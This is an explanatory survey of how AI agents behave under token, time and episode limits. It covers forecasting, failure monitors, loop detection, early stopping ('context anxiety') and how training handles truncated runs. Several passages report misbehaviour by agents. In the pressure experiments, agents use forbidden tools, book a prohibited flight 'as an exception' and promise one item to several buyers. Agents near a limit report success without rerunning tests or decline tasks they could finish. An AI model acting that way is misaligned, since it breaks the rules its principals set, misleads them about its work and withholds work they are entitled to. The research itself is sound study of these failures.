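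On SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.4, the learned forecast at the start of a task was off by 144,000 tokens on average, or 30% of typical use. This was hardly better than GPT-5.4's own estimate, which was off by 152,000. During the run, the average error in predicting the remaining token use was 80,000 tokens for the learned forecast and 126,000 for GPT-5.4.

The model's estimates were also overconfident. At the start of a task, its ranges should have contained the true total 90% of the time but did so only 52.7% of the time. The program's ranges were twice as wide and contained the total 82% of the time.

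A harness can use such forecasts to stop a run early, when the tokens already spent plus the predicted remaining use exceed the budget. A plain cap would let the same run continue until it had used the whole budget. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded runs at seven budgets. Stopping runs based on forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens on average than a plain cap, while the same share of runs reached their recorded end. The reduction was 35% at the tightest budget, 174,000 tokens, and 8% at the loosest, 604,000.

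Asking the model itself at every step worked worse than a plain cap. It used an average of 300,000 tokens per run, including those used for the questions, compared with 215,000 under the cap, and fewer runs reached their end. The replay doesn't measure whether those runs solved the task, so a run that reaches its end with a wrong patch counts the same as one that fixes the bug.

### Monitors that predict failure

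Other programs estimate a run's chance of success and stop it if it looks likely to fail, even if it has plenty of budget left. Their developers train them on finished runs labelled as successes or failures.

*AgentStop* (Pham, Katevas and colleagues, 2026) is designed to save battery power on laptops, so it uses signals that the model already produces. After each step, the harness records the ten least likely tokens the model chose, the length of its output and its overlap with the previous step. Low token probabilities suggest that the model is unsure, and a large overlap suggests that it is repeating itself. The monitor checks each run once, after a preset step.

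In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, to predict failure from the first step in a crafting game and a simulated web shop. Signals from the agent's visible behaviour became useful only around the third or fourth step, by which time more than a third of the runs had already finished. The method requires access to the activations, so customers of a closed service can't use it.

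Checking more often also creates more chances to stop a successful run. If each of six checks wrongly stops 2% of the successful runs that reach it, and the errors are independent, together they stop about 11% of successful runs. Ruan and colleagues therefore limit the false-stop rate for the whole run and divide that limit among the checks. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor lets at least 99% of successful runs finish, a developer needs 299 successful test runs without one false stop.

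Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a small language model to monitor coding runs by reading the task description and the last eight steps. It learned from the final outcome of each run and from how many of the relevant tests passed after each edit. Failed runs tend to be long, so a monitor's apparent skill may come partly from counting steps. With one agent, a rule based only on the step count saved 11.4% of tokens, while the monitor saved 20.4% at the same target for false stops.

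In *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the monitor is also a small language model. It reads the last three steps of a coding run at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on. The table compares the four monitors, but their savings are calculated on different bases.

| Monitor | Agents tested | Saving | Successful runs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | One 30B model | 15–20% of the energy wasted on failures | Under 5% |
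| Ruan and colleagues | Three models of 1.7B to 7B | 25–60% of generated tokens | About 10% |
| Wang and colleagues | Four models on SWE-bench Verified | 15–20% of all tokens | About 5% (target) |
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified | 7% of the agent's cost | 1% |

The largest savings come from small models on simple tasks, and from the setting that allows the most false stops. When Ruan and colleagues lowered the limit on false stops to 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, the best saving fell from 60% to 45%.

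Stopping a run frees money for another attempt, but that attempt may fail in the same way. Wang and colleagues used a sensitive alarm that stopped about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, then restarted every stopped run. Restarting from scratch barely changed the success rate, which was 66.8% with the alarm and 66.6% without it. Offering the new run the old run's code edits as an optional patch raised the rate to 71.8%. They withheld the old transcript, which could have led the new run to repeat the same mistakes. With a stricter alarm, the patch method raised the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points for three models and used 21% to 37% more tokens than running without it.

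### When a monitor pays for itself

Liang and colleagues give a condition for when monitoring lowers the cost per success. Let *g* be the share of the agent's cost that early stopping avoids, *m* the cost of the monitor as a share of the agent's cost, and *r* the share of successful runs that it wrongly stops. The total cost changes by a factor of 1 − *g* + *m* and the number of successes by a factor of 1 − *r*, so:

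$$\frac{\text{new cost per success}}{\text{old cost per success}} = \frac{1 - g + m}{1 - r}$$

The cost per success falls only if *g* > *m* + *r*. The results on SWE-bench Verified show how much the monitor's own cost matters.

| Monitor | Agent | Cost avoided (*g*) | Monitor's cost (*m*) | Successes lost (*r*) | Change in cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StopLoss | GPT-5.6 Luna | 7% | 2% | 1% | −4.5% |
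| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | 18% | 117% | 8% | +117% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 45% | 4% | +35% |

Running GPT-5.6 Sol as a monitor cost more than running the agent it monitored. Opus 5 was the best predictor in the study. Given a window from a failed run and one from a successful run at a similar cost, it rated the failed one riskier about 75% of the time, compared with about 62% for StopLoss on Luna's runs. Opus 5 still raised the cost per success, because its checks cost more than they saved. But on a subset of SWE-bench Pro, where the Sonnet agent's runs were more expensive, Opus 5 lowered the cost per success by 27%.

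Stopping runs early can lower the cost per success and still leave the developer worse off. On SWE-bench Verified, the 425 Luna runs cost $28.44 and solved 306 tasks. StopLoss saved about $1.55 after subtracting its own cost but lost three solutions, a saving of about 52 cents per lost solution. If a solution is worth $5 and nobody reruns the stopped tasks, the developer loses nearly ten times as much as StopLoss saves.

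The loss was larger on SWE-bench Pro. The developers had set the alarm to stop at most 5% of successful runs in their calibration data, but on this benchmark it stopped 40 of the 144 runs in which Luna would have solved the task (27.8%). The cost per success fell by 24%. One likely reason for the lost successes is that successful runs were longer on SWE-bench Pro and went through more checks. Developers therefore need to calibrate the alarm on the kind of runs they plan to monitor.

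### Catching loops

A harness can detect some stuck runs without prediction, because the agent repeats the same action. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one unnamed model called the same tool with the same arguments on at least three consecutive steps in 12.4% of runs, and another did so in 28.9%.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a loop as the same action appearing twice within a window of *W* steps:

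$$a_i = a_j \quad \text{for some } i < j \text{ with } j - i \le W$$

Here *a_i* is the tool call at step *i*, including its arguments. The harness stores a short code for each call and compares the codes, which takes almost no compute. A variant acts only after *k* repetitions.

The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) catches such loops within three repetitions. Its developers added this rule after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist, which the existing step limit was too coarse to catch. If the accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill kept making identical calls, a three-repetition rule would have stopped it after about $10.

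Exact matching misses an agent that clicks a few pixels away each time, and counting only consecutive repeats misses one that alternates between two actions. *CANDID* (2026), on agents that operate a computer through its screen, treats clicks near the same spot as repeats and acts on the third within a short window. It also looks for cycles of two to four actions. Because these rules can misfire, the system then asks the model to confirm that the next action would continue the loop.

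Repeating an action is often correct. In the auth.ts run, the agent ran the same tests before and after its edit, and a rule that compares only actions could wrongly flag this as a loop. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) therefore counts how often the agent has taken the same action in the same state, such as the same location with the same objects in hand. The state excludes the step number and the transcript, which change even when the agent is stuck. In the auth.ts run, the edit changes the state, so the second test run wouldn't count as a repeat.

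*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests checking only the state, without comparing actions, and raising an alarm when nothing has changed for a set number of steps. This catches an agent that tries many different actions to no effect, but it can also stop one that is reading through a large codebase before making its first edit.

A run can continue after a loop is detected. The agent in *Stop Going in Circles* normally uses a fast decision model. When that model is about to repeat itself, a language model chooses up to two actions before the fast model resumes. The terminal agent prompts the user to allow the repeated call or break the loop. If the user allows it, the call goes through once and the detector turns back on. When no user is present, the harness needs a default, such as telling the agent to try something else and ending the run if the loop returns.

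## Early stopping and rushed work near a limit

As a limit approaches, an agent may wrap up early, narrow or decline the task, submit work it hasn't checked, or break a rule to finish in time. It may do so even when it has misjudged the limit. Researchers have run experiments on rule-breaking, but most of the evidence on the other three behaviours comes from companies' accounts of their own products.

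| Behaviour | Example on the auth.ts task | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapping up early | The agent fixes one of the three tests and stops with most of its budget left | Reports from two companies |
| Narrowing or declining | It offers to fix only one test, or replies that the budget is too small | One company's warning and one study of token estimates |
| Submitting unchecked work | It edits the code and reports success without rerunning the tests | Reports of shortcuts, without rates |
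| Breaking a rule | It deletes the failing tests, which its instructions forbid | Three experiments |

Cutting work short can be the right choice when the limit is real. An agent with one step left after its edit can run the tests or write its report, but not both. If it writes the report, it can usefully say that the tests haven't run yet, but claiming success would be misleading even if the edit turns out to be correct.

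### "Context anxiety" in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known case of wrapping up early involves Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Devin, Cognition's coding agent. Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, reported that the model raised Devin's scores on the company's full-task tests by 12%, but behaved so differently from earlier models that Cognition had to rethink Devin's design. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, notes from Cognition's longer post, *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*, that the model tracks its own context length, summarises aggressively near the end, and writes its thoughts and observations into files.

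Fortune (2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5 began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions as it neared its context limit. Cognition's researchers saw it cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it seemed to be running out of space, even if plenty remained. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and it gave these wrong estimates as very precise figures. Cognition called the behaviour "context anxiety", a term that describes what the model does and doesn't imply that it feels anything.

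Cognition worked around this by turning on a test mode with a context window of 1 million tokens but limiting use to 200,000. According to Fortune, this restored the model's normal behaviour. A transcript of 180,000 tokens fills 90% of a 200,000-token window but only 18% of a million-token one. The cap keeps the model far from the larger limit, even if its estimates are somewhat off. But the model no longer prepares for the real cutoff, so the harness has to compact the transcript or save the work in time.

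The workaround also suggests that the model hurried because of how much space it seemed to have left in its context window. The transcripts were as long as before, so a larger window wouldn't have helped if their length alone had caused the hurry. This is an observation from product development, though, and Cognition may have changed other parts of Devin at the same time.

### Why a fresh start helped more than a summary

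Anthropic saw the same behaviour when it used Sonnet 4.5 to build whole applications over several hours. Freeing space in the window through compaction wasn't enough to prevent it, so Anthropic had the harness clear the window completely and start a new agent with a written handover of the state of the work and the next steps.

According to Anthropic, compaction doesn't give the agent "a clean slate", so the anxiety can persist. This could be because a summary of hours of work still reads like the late stage of a job, when wrapping up is normal. It could also be because harnesses tend to compact when the window is nearly full, so the agent works close to its limit before every compaction. A new agent could fill its window too, but Anthropic's harness had each agent build one feature at a time and then hand over, which gave it a natural place to stop before space ran short.

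A reset makes the harness more complicated, adds delay and uses extra tokens. It also depends on the first agent leaving a clear note about what remains to be done. If the first agent on the auth.ts task writes only "fixed" instead of "edit made, tests not yet rerun", the next agent may move on without testing the edit.

When Anthropic switched to Claude Opus 4.5, it found that the model had "largely removed that behavior on its own". The engineers dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, saying the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". Both accounts are engineers' judgements without published rates of early stopping, so they don't establish whether Opus 4.5 never stops early or just does so less often. They show that a remedy for one model can become unnecessary overhead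 with the next, so developers should test each new model with and without it.

### Models of late 2026

Newer models still react early to a context limit, but less harmfully. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) studies agents that decide for themselves when to compact. It measures how full the context budget is when a model first compacts, with and without an instruction to consider compacting only at 85%.

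| Model | Context budget (tokens) | First compaction with the instruction (median) | Without it (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 128,000 | About 84% full | 29% full |
| DeepSeek | 256,000 | 83% full | 40% full |
| Claude Opus | 128,000 | Almost never compacts | 16% full |

Without the instruction, Opus typically compacted after about 20,000 tokens, with more than 100,000 still free. The instruction had less effect on the GPT model in the study.

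The study also applies the term "context anxiety" to early compaction, but an agent that compacts early keeps working, while Sonnet 4.5 sometimes left the task unfinished. Early compaction can save money. On a set of office questions with a budget of 32,000 tokens, Kimi K3 processed 41% fewer input tokens when it controlled its own compaction than it did under the study's other method. But a summary may drop a detail the agent needs later. Many models are trained to keep their context short, so some early compaction may be deliberate rather than caused by a misjudged limit. Adding one line to the prompt made Kimi and DeepSeek compact later.

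Cognition trusts a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to work through the night, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story from July 2026. This suggests that early stopping is no longer a serious problem in Devin, but the story is promotional and doesn't measure early stopping.

### Narrowing or declining the task

According to Anthropic's guide to task budgets, a model that can see its token budget may decline a task, cut its scope sharply or stop early with a partial result if the budget is much too small. The guide's example is a budget of 20,000 tokens for a coding job that would take several hours. Anthropic advises developers who see unexpected refusals after setting a budget to raise it before they investigate other settings. Anthropic doesn't say how often models respond in these ways.

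Declining a task can be sensible if the agent has almost no chance of finishing within the budget. Completing a smaller version may be even better if the user can build on it later. The agent causes harm when it narrows the task without saying so or declines work it could have finished.

*Lost in Context* (2026) measured the token estimates behind such decisions. Models that showed context anxiety overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24%, while models that attempted the problem without showing it underestimated by 19%, a statistically significant difference. Bai and colleagues and *BAGEN* also found low estimates in agents. The study's hypothesis is that the model first overestimates the tokens it needs, expects the problem to take too many, and then declares it unsolvable and gives up without a real attempt.

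A model that overestimates the tokens a task needs by 24% will wrongly reject the task only if it needs between 81% and 100% of the available tokens. An average error of 24% therefore can't explain why a model would quit with most of its tokens left, though individual estimates may be much further off.

The cause is also uncertain, because harder problems could lead to both higher estimates and more giving up. In the study, wrong solutions with signs of context anxiety used more tokens than wrong solutions without them. This doesn't fit the hypothesis well, since the model evidently did a lot of work before it failed. A better test would give the model a corrected estimate before it decides whether to attempt a problem. If it then attempts more problems, the bad estimate was at least part of the cause.

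### Submitting unchecked work

Cognition's report that Sonnet 4.5 cut corners is the most direct evidence that agents skip checks near a limit, but it doesn't include how often this happened. *When May an Agent Stop?* found that agents also skip checks when no limit is near, so a skipped check near a limit doesn't prove that the limit was the cause.

Researchers could measure the effect of a limit by giving an agent the same repair tasks with different stated budgets, while keeping the real cap the same and high enough for every run to finish. They would then record whether the agent ran the tests after its last edit and, if it didn't, whether it reported this in its closing message. Success rates alone wouldn't be enough, because an agent with a smaller budget solves fewer tasks even if it checks everything it can.

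Sometimes the harness prevents the agent from checking its work by withholding the tools and requiring a final answer. A developer can reduce this risk by having the harness run the tests after the agent stops, outside the agent's budget. The agent then gains nothing by skipping checks to save tokens, and nobody has to rely on its claim of success.

### Breaking rules under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest experiment on pressure. It tested twelve models on 979 simulated tasks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (AI systems copying themselves or acquiring resources). Each task offers a safe tool and a forbidden one. In its instructions, the agent is told that either tool would do the job, that it must not use the forbidden one, and what harm that tool would cause. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns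 that the fault lies in the system behind the tool.

The agent first has up to 12 turns without pressure. It then receives a message that adds pressure and has up to 12 more turns. This cycle repeats, with each message more severe than the last, until the agent uses the forbidden tool or has received 12 messages. The researchers ran every task under each of six kinds of pressure separately. In the time condition, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. In the resource condition, the agent loses computing power, memory and tool calls. The table shows how many runs used the forbidden tool.

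| Model | Before any pressure | All six kinds of pressure | Time | Lack of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 12.6% | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 15.9% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 81.8% | 81.2% |
| Average of twelve models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 46.4% | 48.2% |

When asked directly, the models correctly answered in more than 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the forbidden tool.

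The increase from 18.6% to 46.9% overstates the effect of pressure. The score counts a run if the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point, so it can only rise as the run goes on. A model with a constant 5% chance of using the tool in each of the thirteen rounds would score 5% before the first message and 49% by the end, even though pressure had no effect on it. GPT-4o's scores of 4.7% and 46.1% are very close to those.

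The timing suggests that the messages had some effect. Of GPT-4o's eventual violations, 8.5% occurred before the first message and 22.3% in the round after it. But the first message was also the mildest, and no later round had nearly as large a share. The agent may have reacted more to being told to continue after the safe tool had failed than to how tight the deadline was. A comparison group that received twelve neutral reminders would separate these two effects.

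The results also provide little evidence about deadlines in particular, because the averages for the six kinds of pressure all fall between 42.8% and 49.0%, with time pressure in the middle. Changing the forbidden tool's name had a clearer effect. When the researchers gave it a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings, its average use rose from 46.9% to 64.2%.

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, tested agents on travel planning, web tasks, tool use and a medical scenario. In one example, a user urgently needs to reach Tokyo by 9:00, but the rules forbid air travel and the fastest train arrives five hours late. The agent searches for trains several times, then books a flight "as an exception". Without the urgent wording, it follows the rule and explains that no permitted route exists.

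Adherence, the average share of applicable rules that the agent followed at each step, fell for all five models under high pressure, from 0.711 to 0.545 for GPT-4o and from 0.692 to 0.468 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o reached its goal more often under pressure (69.0% of runs against 60.9%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so less often (58.5% against 66.3%). Breaking rules therefore didn't always help agents reach their goals, even though the study counted goals reached that way. The high-pressure condition combined deadlines with dead ends and urgent language, so the share of these changes due to time pressure is unknown.

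Under high pressure, repeating the rules prominently in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's adherence from 0.328 to 0.409 but lowered GPT-4o's from 0.545 to 0.511. Jiang and Tang also tried keeping the urgent messages and failed attempts away from the part of the agent that makes the plan. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's adherence under pressure from 0.468 to 0.558, but GPT-4o's only from 0.545 to 0.561. Qwen3-32B scored 0.354, lower than the 0.409 it reached when the rules were repeated.

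Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest comparison in *BazaarBench*, a simulated online market where 100 agents buy and sell second-hand goods. They ran three markets for 30 simulated days, saved them, and then continued copies of each for another week, with the same 20 agents running on one of five tested models. In some copies, these agents kept their ordinary instructions. In others, they also had to complete at least three sales within five days and two purchases within three days.

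With the targets and deadlines, the agents tried to promise one item to several buyers 107 times, up from 71, with increases for all five models. They also agreed to more deals, 1,921 instead of 1,457, so the rate of these attempts rose only from about 4.9 to 5.6 per 100 deals. Most of the increase came with the extra trading, but that doesn't reduce the harm to a buyer whose promised tablet goes to someone else. Some agents may have lost track of their promises rather than knowingly broken a rule.

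The two conditions differed in more than the deadlines, because the added instructions also set sales targets, a payment deadline and a price limit for purchases. A target of three sales could lead to double promises even without a date. The pressure also had little effect on sales results, as 12% of the agents given the targets met both, compared with 7% of the agents that never received them.

### Three possible explanations

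The first explanation is that the agent responds sensibly to the limit it perceives. Cognition's workaround fits this, because the behaviour disappeared when the window seemed larger. On this account, Sonnet 4.5 made a reasonable decision based on a wrong estimate. The explanation also fits an agent declining a job of several hours on a budget of 20,000 tokens.

The second explanation is that the model learned the habit in training, where runs that went past a limit received no reward. The improvement in Opus 4.5 is some evidence for this. Opus 4.5 came from the same company as Sonnet 4.5 and probably learned from much the same human writing, so a change in later training is a likely reason for the improvement. But Opus 4.5 may simply be better at estimating how much space it has left.

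The third is that models imitate people, who rush and cut corners before deadlines and write about doing so. If so, the wording of a deadline should matter as well as the time left. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* supports this. It compared the negotiating agents that had a countdown with others that were told only that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency. The agents with the reminder reached agreement more often, although they weren't told how much time was left. Hurrying helped in these negotiations because agents that ran out of time got no deal. The result could also be explained by models learning in training to follow instructions, since "act with urgency" is an instruction and a countdown isn't.

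The explanations lead to different predictions, which researchers could test on the same tasks:

| Change | Sensible response | Habit from training limits | Imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a larger limit, with the same transcript | Less early stopping | Little change if the habit depends on the length of the run | Less early stopping |
| Add urgent wording, with the same number of tokens left | No change | No change, unless training used such wording | More rushing |
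| Test the model before its reinforcement learning | Depends on how well it can plan | Little or no early stopping | Rushing already present |

More than one explanation may be right. A model could learn to hurry from human writing, become more prone to it through training, and then hurry because of a poor estimate of the space left. The third test is the most informative, but outsiders can rarely run it on commercial models because it needs a saved copy from before reinforcement learning. Developers of open models could let outsiders run it by releasing that copy alongside the finished model.

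## How episode limits in training shape when agents stop

An agent that hurries or stops early may have learned to do so in training, where its runs were also limited. The training program cuts off any rollout (also called an episode) that reaches a set number of steps, tokens or minutes. What the model learns from the cutoff depends on how the program scores the unfinished work.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues worked out how training should treat time limits that are part of a task and those imposed from outside it in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). For example, the limit comes from outside when a simulated robot learns to walk. The task has no natural end, and developers reset the robot every few hundred steps only to give it more varied practice.

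### Limits that belong to the task

If a task really has a deadline, the best action depends on the time left, so the agent needs to be able to see it. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, a car in a slow queue has to reach an exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward one slot with a probability of 50%. Overtaking works 80% of the time, but 10% of the time it causes a crash that ends the episode. With one slot to go and one step left, the car should overtake. With two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if the queue hasn't moved. This gets it to the exit 90% of the time, compared with 88% if it overtakes at once. An agent that can't see the time left must treat both situations the same way. In the experiment, agents given the remaining time as an input learned to adjust their risks, while those without it settled on various worse strategies.

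Rushing can therefore be the correct behavior to learn. A simulated one-legged robot whose input included the time learned to throw itself forward just before the end of each 300-step episode. The jump gained some distance, and the fall carried no penalty because the episode was over. In a task without a deadline, the same habit would leave the robot on the ground.

An agent doesn't need a countdown if the limit never changes. As Pardo and colleagues point out, it can measure the elapsed time itself. A language model can estimate this from the length of its transcript. A model always trained with a limit of 50 steps could learn to finish near step 50 without being told the limit, and could then do the same in a run that allows 500.

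### Limits that exist only in training

When the limit is only a training convenience, the agent should behave as if the task went on. Many reinforcement learning methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each state. The value is the total reward still to come, with rewards shrinking by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. After a step that earns reward *r* and leads to state *s'*, the critic should learn from this target:

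$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

Here *V*(*s'*) is the critic's estimate for the next state. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step in a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99. The true value at every step is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If training cuts each episode after 100 steps and treats the cut as a real ending, the value appears to be 63.4 at the first step and 1 at the last, although the agent's situation is the same. A critic that doesn't take the time step as input and averages these returns would learn a value of about 37. The correct target also includes the estimated rewards after the cut. At the first step, those rewards add 0.99^100 × 100 = 36.6, bringing the total to 100.

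With this correction, the one-legged robot, trained in 200-step episodes, hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

### When the only reward comes at the end

An agent built on a language model usually receives a reward only when it finishes a run, so a rollout cut off at the episode limit has none. GRPO and similar methods also don't train a critic that could estimate what the reward would have been. The training program has to score the rollout as a failure, score the unfinished work, or leave the rollout out of the update.

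Suppose an agent attempts a coding task eight times. Two rollouts submit working code, two submit broken code, and four reach the step limit, two of them with working code. The table shows the advantage of each kind of rollout, which is its reward minus the group's average.

| Treatment of truncated rollouts | Submitted, works | Submitted, broken | Cut off, works | Cut off, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
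| Score 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Score −0.5 | +1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Score the code as it stands | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Leave out, but count as 0 in the average | +0.75 | −0.25 | none | none |
| Leave out of the average too | +0.5 | −0.5 | none | none |

A score of zero favours submitting something before the limit. Let *q* be the chance that the current work is right, *q'* the chance after more work, and *h* the risk that the limit arrives before the agent can submit the improved version. Submitting now is better if:

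$$q > (1 - h)\,q'$$

If more work would raise the chance of success from 40% to 50%, the agent should submit now when the risk of truncation, *h*, is above 20%. At the last allowed step, *h* is 1, so any answer with some chance of being right is worth submitting. An agent that can see the limit can work almost until the end, but one that can't has to submit earlier to be safe. Giving truncated runs a score of zero can therefore teach agents both to rush submissions and to stop early.

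A stuck agent also has no reason to stop when a wrong answer and a truncated run both score zero. A negative score for truncation gives the agent a reason to stop, but it also raises the relative value of wrong answers. In the example, a truncation score of −0.5 raises the advantage of broken code from −0.25 to zero. A score of −1 would raise it to +0.25, so training would make the agent more likely to submit broken code.

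If unfinished work is scored when the agent reaches the limit, the agent doesn't need to rush, but it also has no need to submit. Working code gets the same score whether the agent submits it or keeps going until the limit. If further edits improve the code more often than they break it, the agent does best by never submitting.

Leaving truncated rollouts out avoids punishing good work that ran out of time, but endless runs then go unpunished too. Let *C* be the event that a rollout finishes before the limit. If a truncated run is worth nothing to the user, the average reward is:

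$$E[R] = P(C) \times E[R \mid C]$$

When the program drops truncated rollouts from both the update and the average, training raises only the success rate among finished runs. Suppose one version of an agent finishes 90% of its runs and gets half of those right, so it solves 45% of tasks. Another finishes 30% and gets 80% of those right, so it solves 24%. Training pushes the agent toward the second version. An agent that is unsure of its answer can avoid a penalty by running until it hits the limit.

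Counting truncated rollouts as zeros in the average restores some pressure to finish. In the fourth row of the table, the advantages of the four submissions add up to +1, so training makes submitting more likely overall, whereas in the last row they add up to zero. *Video-o3* (2026), which trains a model to find clues in long videos, keeps the pressure to finish by calculating advantages over the whole group before setting them to zero for any rollout that exceeded the turn or length limit.

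### What training runs do with truncated rollouts

Leaving truncated answers out of training became popular through *DAPO* (2025), a training method for mathematical reasoning, under the name "overlong filtering". *DAPO* argues that penalizing an answer for its length can punish sound reasoning and give the model an unclear signal about what it did wrong. In its tests, the filtering made training more stable and raised accuracy on the AIME competition.

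Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) trained a coding agent based on the model Qwen3-32B, ignoring rollouts that filled the context window, reached the maximum number of steps or ran for more than 20 minutes. After 200 rounds of training on about 4,500 programming tasks, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%.

Together AI's main reason is that an agent can come across a working patch without knowing it. It might have the right fix within ten steps and then edit random files until the limit. If the tests still pass and the program rewards the run, training reinforces the random edits too. Rewarding only deliberate submissions should encourage the agent to test its work before submitting. This is a good argument against scoring unfinished code, but it doesn't explain why omitting the run is better than giving it a score of zero, which would also withhold the reward.

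In a comparison on the smaller Qwen3-14B, filtering prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. Together AI also credits filtering with reducing the reasoning per step, because responses got shorter while runs took more steps. That observation comes from a run with filtering on, so something else in the training may have caused the change.

*rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports the opposite. Filtering brought no benefit and increased the share of overlong rollouts, because the model received no signal to correct them. The developers went back to a negative reward, which taught the model to repeat itself less.

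The length of the limit may explain part of this disagreement. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) tested filtering while training a model to reason about mathematics in stages. Filtering helped in the first stage, which had an 8,000-token limit. In the fourth, where the limit was 32,000, training without filtering gave better results and shorter answers. The later stage also started from a better-trained model, so the limit may not be the only cause. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found a similar pattern. Filtering helped substantially at 8,000 tokens but led to longer answers at 20,000, where most of the truncated answers were repetitive or never-ending.

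Penalizing truncated rollouts makes sense when the episode limit is generous, because most of the rollouts it cuts off are stuck in loops. A tight limit also cuts off agents that are working well, and penalizing those adds noise to the training signal. Developers can read a sample of their truncated rollouts to see which case applies before deciding whether to penalize them.

The clearest test of the incentive to run on comes from Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*. They used PPO, a method that trains a critic alongside the model, called the actor. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer and compared three treatments:

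| Truncated rollouts used to train | Result |
|---|---|
| Actor and critic | Reward collapses repeatedly |
| Neither | Reward rises among finished answers, but the share of truncated answers approaches 100% |
| Critic only | Highest overall reward and the most stable training, with one late spike in truncation |

A critic trained only on finished answers learns their average reward. The actor then trains against that average, so nothing encourages it to finish, as in the last row of the earlier table. A critic also trained on truncated answers learns a lower average, so finished answers compare better against it. Zhou and colleagues saw truncation rise in mathematics too when they left truncated answers out of both the actor and critic updates. Both tests used single long answers, so they don't show how strong the effect is in agents that use tools.

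Agent papers from 2026 differ in what they do when an agent reaches a limit. *RUBAS* (2026), on training agents to act safely, gives every truncated run −0.5 because its scoring rubric can't reliably judge an incomplete run. *Long-MDR* (2026), on research agents, penalises individual reasoning turns that use up their token limit without producing a tool call or a correct answer, so the penalty falls on the part of the run that went wrong. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) discards some failed runs because a few mistakes in a very long run would otherwise penalise all its correct steps. It also warns that short successful runs finish first and reach the training update sooner, which may overfit the model to simple patterns.

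*AdaTurn* (2026) requires an answer at the turn limit and trains on the result. Its agents inspect images over several turns. It compares them with Mini-o3, whose training left out runs that exceeded the turn limit. When both were allowed four turns, AdaTurn's agents did better on most benchmarks, and most of the advantage remained at 32 turns. Training on the whole rollout worked better than training only on the forced answer, probably because a good final answer depends on what the agent looked at earlier.

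*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026), on search agents, makes a distinction similar to Pardo and colleagues'. A rollout that reaches the agent's own interaction limit receives the normal reward from the environment. If the training program stops a rollout only to save computing power, it estimates the rollout's potential from how informative the searches have been. The best version gives this estimate half weight at first, which reduces the risk of over-rewarding incomplete rollouts, and full weight later in training.

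In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) train teams of up to nine agents with a limit on elapsed time and give credit for partial work. A team's reward is whatever it has earned when the time runs out or it decides to finish. If the reward came only at the end, a run cut off by the limit could teach the model nothing. They therefore focus on tasks where progress can be measured at any moment, such as trading, games with points, and software projects scored by the share of tests passed.

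Zarov and colleagues note that two teams with the same score get the same reward even if one finishes much earlier. Their limit encourages agents to work in parallel, because they get more done before the episode ends, but it doesn't encourage them to stop once they can achieve nothing more. Developers can instead let agents run past the budget and change the reward, as Lamb and colleagues do in most of their experiments.

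### Raising the limit during training

Training with a low step limit takes less compute but may teach the agent to stop too soon. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on agents that carry out tasks on websites. Its method trains the model to imitate only successful rollouts, so failed runs have no direct effect. The limit determines which successes are available for training. With a limit of five steps, on tasks that typically need about six, the model can imitate only the quickest solutions.

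The agent with the five-step limit learned fast and then got worse. In later tests it often stopped prematurely, even though it was allowed many more steps. This is the most direct evidence here that a training limit can teach an agent to stop early, and it makes it more plausible that context anxiety has a similar origin. But the low limit also gave the agent fewer and shorter successes to learn from, which may explain some of the decline. An agent with a 20-step limit learned slowly, and at first treated actions such as going back or clicking random links as if they had led to success.

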